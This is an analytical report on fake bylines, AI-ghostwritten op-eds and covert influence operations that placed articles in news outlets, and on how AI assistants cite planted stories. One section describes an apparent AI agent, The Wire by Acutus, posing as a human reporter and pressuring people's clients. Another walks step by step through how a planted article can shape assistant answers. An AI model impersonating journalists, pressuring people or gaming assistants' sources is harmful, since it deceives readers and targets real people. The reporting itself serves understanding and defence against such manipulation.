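Wired later said that the feature had not gone through a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, both of which a first-time contributor should generally get. Its editors became suspicious only when Blanchard insisted on an unusual method of payment. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays over concerns about their authors' identities or truthfulness. Across some of them, the same parent's children changed age and gender, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*.

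The belief that a model wrote Blanchard's articles rests partly on editors' judgement of their style. The evidence of fabrication is firmer, because it includes claimed reporting from a town that doesn't exist. Tobitt suggests the motive was simply the fees. Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for a commission, and Wired's narrative features start at around $2,500. Nothing in the reporting connects Blanchard to a client.

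In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column about the gig economy by an invented columnist. The editor, Kevin Edwards, saw nothing odd until the author sent an invoice in a different name. The social media links in the author's emails were dead or nonexistent, and the profile picture was AI-generated. Edwards then withdrew three more columns that showed similar signs.

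This kind of accident is less likely to expose a covert placement, because a PR firm that a company pays to place an op-ed can offer it to the newspaper for free.

### The crypto writers and MarketAcross

In May 2026, Press Gazette questioned whether four writers on cryptocurrency were real people. Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind had together written more than 1,000 articles for over 30 outlets, including Forbes and VentureBeat. *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities* (Waugh, 2026) reports that all four ignored requests to verify their identities and that none of the outlets could vouch for them. One editor regularly exchanged emails with Jackson but never managed to get him on a video call.

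Waugh found evidence linking the writers to MarketAcross, an Israeli PR firm for the blockchain industry. All four had written favourably about cryptocurrencies connected to the firm. An old website of Kuznetsov's gave the same address as InboundJunction, a company with the same founders and staff as MarketAcross. Benzinga, a finance site, had tagged Jackson's articles with MarketAcross's name, which suggests they were promotional or sponsored.

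Liebkind wrote two articles promoting Gladius, a start-up that had hired MarketAcross to interest investors. Gladius raised $12.7 million by selling a new cryptocurrency, then collapsed, and the investors lost their money. An investor who read Liebkind's articles as independent advice would have had good reason to ask who he was.

MarketAcross's managing partner, Itai Elizur, denied that the firm was behind the writers. He told Press Gazette that InboundJunction does not employ journalists, that its staff do not operate any of the profiles, and that it has no personal contact details for the four writers. He said it works with thousands of contacts, including media brokers and other third parties, and that any activity by the writers appeared to be years old. He added that the company was suing two former employees over allegations including fraud, and asked Press Gazette to bear this in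 mind if its information had come from them.

The shared address and the repeated promotion of clients point to some relationship, but they don't show who wrote the articles. A broker could have placed them for the firm. The writers might also be real people using pen names, which are common in cryptocurrency.

There is little evidence that language models were involved. An image detector classified the profile pictures of Kuznetsov and Jackson as AI-generated, but Kuznetsov's first article dates from 2015. Aureliano and Liebkind, who account for about 600 of the articles, seem to have stopped publishing before ChatGPT was released.

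That September, Press Gazette questioned whether four more writers existed, and the evidence about one of them was stronger. Sadie Ann Williamson claimed to be a consultant in New Zealand who had worked for Deloitte, but Deloitte had no record of her. According to PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (2026), InboundJunction had presented an article of hers about one of its clients as an example of "earned media" and said her coverage was part of a campaign that produced 117 articles.

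That shows the firm took credit for the article, though a PR firm would also take credit for a story by a reporter it had only emailed. If Williamson doesn't exist, "earned media" is the wrong term no matter who invented her, because the outlet chose the article without knowing who wrote it. The publisher, Information Age, and another site, Hacker Noon, removed her work after Press Gazette got in touch.

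### Invented columnists before ChatGPT

An earlier network placed opinion pieces under invented names without using a language model. In 2020, The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed the network, whose fake commentators praised the United Arab Emirates, attacked Qatar and called for tougher sanctions on Iran. They had placed more than 90 pieces in 46 publications, including Newsmax, the Washington Examiner and the Jerusalem Post.

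The campaign used 19 invented authors and seems to have begun in July 2019, according to JTA's *Conservative news outlets were duped into publishing Middle East hot takes*. The invented authors had fake academic credentials and profiles on LinkedIn and Twitter. Coda Story reported that some of their pictures were AI-generated and others were photographs of real people, cropped and flipped to make them harder to trace. Twitter suspended 16 of the network's accounts after The Daily Beast shared its findings.

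Ninety articles in about a year is fewer than two a week, which one writer could manage alone. Keeping 19 personas convincing, with consistent biographies and prompt answers to editors, was probably at least as much work as writing the articles. A language model can help with both, so a similar network today would need fewer staff or could run many more personas.

### The dispute over AI ghostwriting

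Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion section, defended Druckenmiller's article in a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). Gigot wrote that many politicians and chief executives employ speechwriters or hire a writing firm, and asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay. He said that what mattered was the argument the author "makes and stands behind". Druckenmiller said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

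Gigot does not let his own staff use AI to draft columns or editorials. The two rules are consistent if readers want different things from each group. People read a staff columnist partly for the writing, but they read Druckenmiller on bonds because of his decades in the market. His intended audience seems to have agreed, since the financial world paid more attention to the article's substance than to its style, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

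Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism, accepts much of this. In a passage Kennedy quotes, he argues that readers roughly understand how a president's or chief executive's op-ed comes about, so telling them about AI matters less. But he says editors should know who or what wrote the piece and make sure the signatory stands behind every word. This is stricter than Gigot's test, which covers the argument but not every fact.

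Kennedy would require outlets to tell readers about human ghostwriters as well as AI. He expects disclosure to make readers take the argument less seriously, and he thinks they should if the signatory couldn't be bothered to write it. Signatories would therefore have a strong reason to hide the help, so an outlet adopting his rule would need a way to check. The rule could also deter people who know a subject well but write badly.

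LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the opposition came from inside the Journal, where newsroom staff and the union worried about the precedent. Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, objected that AI turns opinion articles into an interchangeable "industrial product".

His objection matters most when one client wants many articles. Suppose a landlords' association opposes a rent law and asks 40 members to sign op-eds for 40 local papers. A model writes 40 versions, each of which names the town and mentions a detail about the member's building. Each member reads the article, agrees with it and signs it. Readers and legislators then see 40 landlords who seem to have reached the same opinion independently, although the association chose the argument for all of them.

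The wording in Gigot's column requires only that signatories stand behind the argument. Each landlord does, so all 40 articles would be acceptable. In an earlier statement about Druckenmiller, Gigot had asked whether an article reflects "an author's original argument". All 40 would fail that standard, because it also requires the argument to come from the signatory.

An association could have hired human ghostwriters to do this, but 40 articles at, say, $400 each would have cost $16,000. A writer producing that many similar pieces would probably also have reused some sentences, which an editor could search for. A model can write 40 differently worded versions for a few dollars.

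A defender of AI ghostwriting could fairly reply that the deception lies in hiding the association's role, and would be just as bad if people had written every word. The association still has to find 40 willing landlords. But AI makes such campaigns cheaper, and so worth running over smaller issues, and a sender prepared to invent the landlords doesn't have to find any. How often this happens is unknown. Russell and colleagues labelled articles one at a time and did not look for a common client behind them.

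Gigot could vouch for Druckenmiller because the Journal had dealt with him for years. An editor at a small paper who gets a column from an unfamiliar landlord can't do that, and has to either spend time checking the writer or take the risk. Edwards told readers of the Mississippi Free Press that he now has to treat new writers with suspicion, which will make it harder for honest ones to get their first column published.

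## Political and state campaigns that reached real news outlets

The invented commentators who praised the United Arab Emirates in 2020 were published without help from a language model. Since then, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has reported that news sites in Peru, South Africa, Argentina and several other countries ran articles that covert campaigns produced with the chatbot. Researchers call such a campaign an influence operation, meaning an at least partly covert attempt to sway public debate or political decisions.

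### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders seldom know what the people running an influence operation hoped to achieve, so they can't easily say whether it worked. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed recording how far an operation spreads instead, because anyone can observe that and check it. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the scale in 2020, and Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses it in its reports. It has six categories:

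| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

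Suppose fake accounts on X claim that a city's tap water is unsafe. If only one conspiracy group shares the claim, the operation is in Category 1. It moves to Category 4 if a newspaper repeats the claim, to Category 5 if a candidate for mayor does, and to Category 6 if the city shuts off the water.

Many operations never get past the lowest category. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese users who generated comments and cartoons for X. Some blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills, and others attacked American tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category 1.

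The operators described below mostly got finished articles directly onto news sites, rather than starting rumours on social media that the press then picks up, as the word "breakout" suggests. One such article can be enough for Category 4, even if the operator paid for it and hardly anyone reads it.

The scale is also less useful for campaigns that don't need a wide audience than for those that try to go viral, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026). The paper cites an operation that Anthropic, another AI company, reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used fake social media personas to promote its clients' political messages. Anthropic said that such operations depend on building relationships and joining communities, which the scale doesn't capture.

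SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a much higher standard, arguing that the only rigorous measure of influence is how far people's behaviour changed compared with what they would probably have done anyway. Nobody has that evidence for the operations below, so their ratings reflect only where the material appeared, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Chinese articles in Latin American newspapers

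In the run-up to the 2024 APEC summit in Peru, a meeting of Pacific Rim governments, several ChatGPT users produced long Spanish articles about American failings by asking the model to translate and expand articles already published in Chinese. News sites often ran the results the same day. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) lists 19 published articles that matched text from these accounts. The articles criticised both main American parties and covered subjects including fentanyl, homelessness, a strike by hotel workers and false claims about Hurricane Helene.

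The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and mostly worked during business hours in mainland China. They also generated short comments insulting Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. Those comments resembled the work of Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably Chinese but did not say that the government ran them.

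Almost all the news sites credited the articles to the same person. Some sites identified that person as the legal representative of Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes is a Chinese company. A curious reader of those articles could therefore have found a Chinese connection, but not a full account of how the articles were produced.

At least part of the campaign seems to have been advertising. Wapa, a Peruvian site, labelled one article "patrocinado" (sponsored). One of the users also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation.

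The list of outlets is also consistent with a commercial deal. Of the 19 articles, 14 appeared in four Peruvian titles that belong to the same publishing group: six in La República, three each in Wapa and El Popular, and two in Líbero. Two others appeared in Mexico's El Universal, two in Ecuador and one in Spain. Líbero is a sports paper, yet it ran one article about masculinity and another about honesty in election speeches. It is hard to see why a sports editor would choose either, so one agreement with the publisher seems more likely than four separate editorial decisions. OpenAI has not established that such an agreement existed, and suggests only that money may explain some of the placements.

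OpenAI rated the operation Category 4 because many people read these sites, but it could not find out how many had read the articles themselves. The company said this was the first time it had seen an operation from China plant long articles in Latin American media.

The model may have mattered less to this campaign than the money did. A professional translator can usually translate about 2,500 words a day, so a small team could have delivered an opinion article on its due date without AI. ChatGPT made that work cheaper, but the operators still needed a publisher willing to run the articles.

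### Dr Manuel Godsin

South Africa's Sunday Independent published an article by Dr Manuel Godsin, whose biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and a job at the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that neither Norway's national research database nor the university's library had any record of him. It also cites a report in Africa Confidential, a newsletter on African politics, that no such person exists. A photograph that websites presented as Godsin also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

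OpenAI traced many of the Godsin articles to an operation it calls No Bell, named after an article that recommended Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said that article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The account probably belonged to someone in Russia, who usually wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian, including edits and detailed comments on ChatGPT's drafts.

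Most of the articles praised Russia or criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One accused Western leaders of aiming disinformation at South Africa. Some covered more local subjects. Three accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls, and another accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. An editor in Johannesburg would have more reason to run those than another article praising Russia.

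OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. For that figure it cites a profile in Muck Rack's database of journalists, so a publicist with a story about African politics might well have pitched him. OpenAI doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote all 53, and some of the user's articles may have run under other names.

At least one site, a Ghanaian news outlet, seems to have done very little editing. Someone had removed the dashes from an article about Ukraine, which garbled a sentence, and the site published it that way.

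The same user wrote for Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A page called Kenya Watchtower was originally named "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had bought it. One page had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave OpenAI the lead that started the investigation. Meta also banned the pages.

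OpenAI placed No Bell at the low end of Category 4 because of the articles on news sites, but it reports no evidence of how they got there. An opinion editor may have accepted them because a doctor from a research centre offered them for free, as many real academics do, or a paid intermediary could have placed them.

### A campaign for an accused cult leader

In 2025, Argentine police arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult. OpenAI later banned accounts that had generated material defending him. The accounts were probably based in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with others likely in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The activity in Pakistan was linked to a business that runs such campaigns for hire, but OpenAI does not identify the client. It named the operation Trolling Stone because it attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant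 guru".

The users had ChatGPT write short articles about ordinary Argentine news for a set of Facebook Pages that posed as local outlets. They also had it translate articles about the Rudnev case from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and then write comments responding to those articles under different names. One page, El Horizonte, listed an editorial address in Argentina, although people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan ran it.

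Most of this was the operation's own accounts talking to each other. Instructions that one user shared with ChatGPT required each fake account to post 20 times a day, but a typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. One reader replied "eh????" when the accounts tried to reach real people by complaining about Rudnev's treatment in comments on Rolling Stone's posts about music.

A few of the articles appeared on Argentine news sites, and the operators then used them as evidence. On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user edited an article that claimed to refute Rolling Stone. Several news sites published it the next day under what appeared to be a Spanish-speaking journalist's name. The fake accounts then cited it in comments attacking the magazine. Readers who followed the links would have found a journalist disagreeing with Rolling Stone on real news sites, with no way of knowing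 that the people posting the links had also worked on the article.

OpenAI rated this operation at the low end of Category 4 as well, because regional outlets seem to have published some of its articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the operators submitted the articles or why the outlets accepted them.

### A think tank built from copied research

The International Burke Institute took much more effort to build than Dr Godsin did, but seems to have had less success with the press. It called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that users in Russia were promoting the institute while telling ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian.

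OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one paper on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the paper's real authors was Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the two.

The users mainly asked ChatGPT to write social media posts linking to the website, and few people saw most of them. OpenAI's models did not write the website's articles, some of which appeared to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after its three parties' colours.

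Telegram channels linked to the operation had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI still put the whole operation at the low end of Category 3, below No Bell, whose most popular Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers. No Bell ranked higher because of its articles on news sites, whose readership nobody has measured, so a higher category doesn't always mean a bigger audience.

The institute could still have become useful to its operators, because an opinion editor who looked up one of its invented experts would have found a research centre with famous names and hundreds of serious-looking pages. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how these people were connected to the users in Russia, or whether they knew about those users.

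### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee and would accept them only in writing. The email gave the article's headline, although Chen had supposedly not finished reporting the story. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies.

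Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was probably software. Chen's publication, The Wire by Acutus, had started on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles without naming an owner, editor or writer. The detector Pangram labelled 69% of the articles fully AI-generated and another 28% partly AI-generated.

The better evidence was in the website's code, which anyone could read. It included a form for creating articles, with a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Other text referred to interviews submitted by an "agent". The site also exposed records of its automated editing. In the median case, someone took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems the software had flagged and published the article 10 seconds later. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though the software had marked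 them as needing revision.

Johnston inferred from this that an AI agent was finding people and interviewing them by email. The code supports his inference well, but without the agent's logs he can't show how much a person supervised it.

At least one expert replied. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. The article quoting him, about hiring people for their skills rather than their degrees, came out eight days before a bill on the subject was due in the House of Representatives. Publicists usually seek coverage from news organisations, but this agent collected a real expert's name and opinion to make an anonymous website look like one.

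Acutus also put pressure on people through the questions it emailed. John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported that it had asked clients of his separate video business whether they knew about his remarks and planned to keep working with him. An email like that can lose someone a contract even if nobody reads the article. Earlier, in February, Acutus had approached the campaign group PauseAI about what it called "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

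The ownership of Acutus is less certain than its automation. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican PR firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Acutus had quoted him praising housing policy in New Hampshire, and several of its articles suited Novus clients, including the drug industry's trade group. This doesn't prove that Novus ran the site, since any publicist might share favourable coverage and be quoted in it, but it is a lot of overlap for a publication with almost no readers. Johnston's article contains no reply from Hynes or Novus.

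Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Zac Moffatt, one of the firm's founders, helps run Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main funders are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes policies that it says stifle innovation. About 15% of Acutus articles were about AI, and these articles tended to make arguments similar to the super PAC's.

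Johnston concluded that the super PAC might be using Acutus. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future then replied in a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". It added that an outside vendor appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

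That statement confirms that a company working for Leading the Future used the platform, but it doesn't name the company, and there is no public evidence that the super PAC ordered any of the articles. OpenAI's connection is even less direct. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that Brockman supports the super PAC in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs its work nor has visibility into it. Obsolete is sceptical, noting that OpenAI's head of global affairs helped to set up the super PAC and that the director of the super PAC's sister organisation called OpenAI a funder in a text message, which OpenAI denies.

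Most of the people who exposed Acutus had been among its targets or work on the opposing side of the AI regulation debate. Their claims about its automation can be assessed without trusting them, because they quoted code that others could check, but their suspicions about OpenAI warrant more caution.

Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers. Nobody has reported that an established outlet republished one, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic. The site had published nothing new since Johnston's investigation. Similar sites have also promoted Democratic candidates. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in important House races.

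### Bought and earned placement

Only one of these operations left much evidence of how its articles got onto news sites:

| Operation | Probable origin | What the model did | Established news sites | How the articles got there | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent | China | Translated and expanded articles | Peru, Mexico, Ecuador, Spain | At least one apparently bought | 4 |
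| No Bell | Russia | Wrote articles and posts | South Africa, Ghana and others | Unknown | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries | Translated and edited articles, wrote comments | Argentina | Unknown | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Wrote posts promoting a website | None reported | – | Low 3 |
| The Wire by Acutus | United States | Drafted articles and apparently interviewed people | None reported | – | Not rated |

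When an operator buys space, the outlet's advertising staff may be the only people who review the article before it runs. No editor has to find it interesting or trust its author. The operator is limited mainly by its budget and by what the outlet will sell. A clear label tells readers that someone paid for the article, but they may still not know who paid, or that the same people are buying similar articles in other countries.

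An earned placement costs the operator nothing but has to get past an editor, which is why Godsin needed a doctorate and an institute. Checking an author's credentials could stop an article like his, but would do little about one that an advertising department had already sold. If the payment is hidden, a bought article looks exactly like an earned one on the page.

Emails between an operator and an editor, or an invoice, would usually settle which kind of placement it was. OpenAI has published neither for No Bell or Trolling Stone, and its accounts don't include an explanation from any editor who ran the articles. The evidence therefore doesn't support counting every placement by these two operations as a successful deception of an editor. If all 19 Sponsored Discontent articles turned out to be advertisements, they would show that some newspapers sell space to buyers they haven't checked,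 but almost nothing about how well ChatGPT can fool an editor.

The articles probably reached more people than the failed posts, since established news sites already have an audience, but nobody has measured the difference. Facebook displays the number of reactions to a post, so everyone can see when one has failed. News sites rarely publish readership figures for individual articles, so outsiders can't tell when hardly anyone has read one.

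Evidence from social media supports the idea that the audience matters more than the text. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, which used ChatGPT to write posts in batches. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the difference probably came mostly from how popular the posting account was. Unlike a new fake account, an established newspaper has readers who come back every day.

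Language models weren't essential for reaching newspapers either, since the invented Middle East commentators had already done so without them. A model makes it easier to write for a newspaper in another language, but none of these cases shows that it makes editors more likely to accept the article.

### What OpenAI can see

Almost everything known about the model's role in the Chinese, Russian and Argentine operations comes from OpenAI. Its investigators can read what a suspicious user asked for and what the model wrote, then search the web for the same text. Researchers who compare press releases with published articles never see the drafts. OpenAI could also see some of the activity surrounding the drafts, such as the Russian manager's edits and the references to receipts.

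Others can check some of OpenAI's findings. The articles are public, Meta found No Bell itself and supplied the first lead, and Africa Confidential had independent doubts about Godsin. But only OpenAI can confirm that a particular account produced a particular article. It infers users' locations from clues such as language and working hours, and usually describes these inferences as likely rather than certain.

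OpenAI also has a stake in what it reports. Its reports publicise its efforts to police its products, and the campaign against data centres attacked an industry it depends on. It benefits from concluding that AI-generated text was not the decisive factor in an operation's success, though the uneven results from identical batches of posts are decent evidence for that view.

The biggest gap is what operators do with other companies' models. The No Bell user also used Google's Gemini. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described a campaign that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and ran Chinese models on its own computers. That user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If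 the user had edited those reports elsewhere, OpenAI might have known only about the refused request.

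## What a planted story does to readers and to AI answers

Nobody has measured whether the articles that covert campaigns placed in Peru, South Africa and Argentina changed anyone's mind. But researchers have tested similar articles on survey participants and found that reading just one can make people much more likely to agree with its main claim. A published story can also reach people who never visit the news site, because AI assistants search the web and use what they find in their answers.

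### Persuasion experiments

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

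In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each gave an opinion on four of the topics without reading anything, then read articles on the other two and gave an opinion on those.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Any of the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better-edited instructions | 46.4% |
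| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited instructions | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates GPT-3's performance, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, whereas a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work. The other rows are a fairer comparison, and in those GPT-3 is within four points of the human writers. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

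The experiment measured what people said immediately after reading an article a researcher had given them. Some may have changed their minds by the next day, and most would never have opened the article on a news site. The size of the audience therefore matters more than who or what wrote the text. If 200 people read an article and the effects were the same outside the experiment, about 46 more of them would agree with its claim after reading the original propaganda, and about 38 more after reading the GPT-3 version. An operator using GPT-3 could make up the difference by finding another 50 readers.

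In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. Until September 2023, the site copied most of its articles from partisan sites. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, as leaked instructions in some of the articles revealed. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its more active period beforehand, on a wider range of subjects.

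The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published afterwards. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The site also changed which outlets it took stories from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect. It does suggest the operators more than doubled their output without a large loss of quality.

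DC Weekly published routine articles mostly to make the site look real, so that it could pass off invented stories as news. A false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, but this does not show that it persuaded them.

Telling readers that AI wrote an article seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly between participants told that an AI wrote the message, those told that a human expert did, and those told nothing. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*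 (2025), readers thought a news article about universal basic income was less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had few other effects.

These results suggest that hiding a language model's authorship makes a planted article little more persuasive. Hiding the client may help much more, though neither experiment tested this. Readers who know that a gas supplier arranged an article against a wind farm have an obvious reason to discount it.

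Repetition may add to the effect, because people tend to judge a claim as truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. A publicist whose story runs in ten local papers gets less repetition, because few people read more than one of them.

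### The same message as news and as advertising

Experiments often fail to support what publicists have long told clients, that people believe a news story more readily than an advertisement. In *Exploring the Comparative Communications Effectiveness of Advertising and Media Placement*, Michaelson and Stacks presented the same information as an advertisement and as a news article. They found no significant difference in credibility or in people's intention to buy, though people who read the news article said they had learned more.

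Eisend and Küster (2010), in *The effectiveness of publicity versus advertising*, combined many earlier studies to weigh the credibility that publicity gains from appearing as news against its effects on how people process and judge the message. The credibility effect was about three times as strong, so publicity was more effective than advertising overall. But this advantage held only for products that people knew little about, and advertising worked better for familiar ones. They also argue that experimental designs tend to understate the benefit of publicity.

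People answer differently when asked to compare sources. The Institute for Public Relations, an industry research body, published a study in which 1,500 people saw a news story, a newspaper advertisement, an advertisement designed to look like an article, and two blog posts. The largest group called the news story the most credible, and nearly half called the disguised advertisement the least credible. The institute's article also lists four earlier studies that found no advantage for news coverage.

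The two kinds of result are compatible. Readers asked to rate the credibility of five examples side by side will think about who produced each one. When they see a single article, which is closer to how people read a newspaper, they may notice only what it says about the product.

Disguised advertisements work well as long as readers don't notice the disguise. Eisend and Küster found them more effective than openly labelled advertising or ordinary publicity, because the company controls the words and still benefits from the outlet's credibility. In the institute's study, people who recognised a disguised advertisement called it "sneaky". A company that secretly pays for an article is therefore betting that it won't be found out. The bet looks best for a little-known company, because it gains the most from news coverage and has the least reputation to lose.

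### How an assistant finds a story

The most detailed account of how AI assistants choose their sources is *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). They collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, then sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again in a way that showed each assistant's searches. Chen and Koudas run the platform that collected the answers. Most of the questions came from work for an American internet provider, so the figures describe commercial questions rather than everything people ask.

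Suppose a regional news site ran an article in March in which an invented technology expert praised a small internet company called Larkfield. In November, someone in the area asks ChatGPT which provider is best for working from home. The answer takes shape in four steps:

1. The model turns the question into about four short search queries. It keeps 43% of the user's words, adds the current year to 23% of queries, and adds a brand that the user never mentioned to 28%.
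2. The search tool returns one ranked list, with an average of 26 pages. Pages rank higher when their meaning matches the queries, but this explains only a little of the order.
3. The model picks about three pages to cite, mostly from the top. It cites 44% of the pages that rank first and 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th.
4. It writes the answer, using those pages and what it learned in training. Of the brands it named that were not in the question, 46% had no support from any cited page that named them.

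All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited came from its searches. The Larkfield article can therefore appear as a source only if a search finds it. But ChatGPT searches when the user asks the question, so an article from March can shape an answer in November, long after most of the news site's readers have forgotten it. The user may see only the sentence about Larkfield and a small link, without the details that might have made a careful reader suspicious of the expert.

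A story might also enter the training data of a later model, which could then recommend Larkfield without searching. Chen and Koudas hypothesize that changing a model's stored information about a brand would affect its searches as well as its answers. How much a single article could contribute is unknown.

Citations are also unstable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice in one day, only 15% of the cited pages overlapped. Over ten weeks, the pattern of which pages it favoured within a website changed almost completely. A publicist's screenshot of a favourable answer therefore shows only that ChatGPT gave that answer once. A high Google ranking doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will retrieve a page either, since 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches.

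The researchers tested small, cheap versions of the models through a connection meant for developers. The versions that most people use may search differently.

### How often assistants rely on the press

Marketers who want to appear in AI answers now talk about generative engine optimisation, the equivalent of improving a site's position in search results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, advise them to "dominate earned media". They asked Google and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rank consumer products, then sorted the sources into company websites, social media and "earned" sites. In the United States, the earned share was much higher for the AI model:

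| Products | Google | GPT-4o with search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 45% | 82% |
| Consumer electronics | 52% | 92% |
| Software | 45% | 73% |

"Earned" here covers review and comparison sites as well as news outlets, and some of those make money when a reader buys something. The questions also favoured review and comparison sites. Someone who asks for the ten best laptops needs a page that ranks laptops, and manufacturers rarely publish one that includes their competitors.

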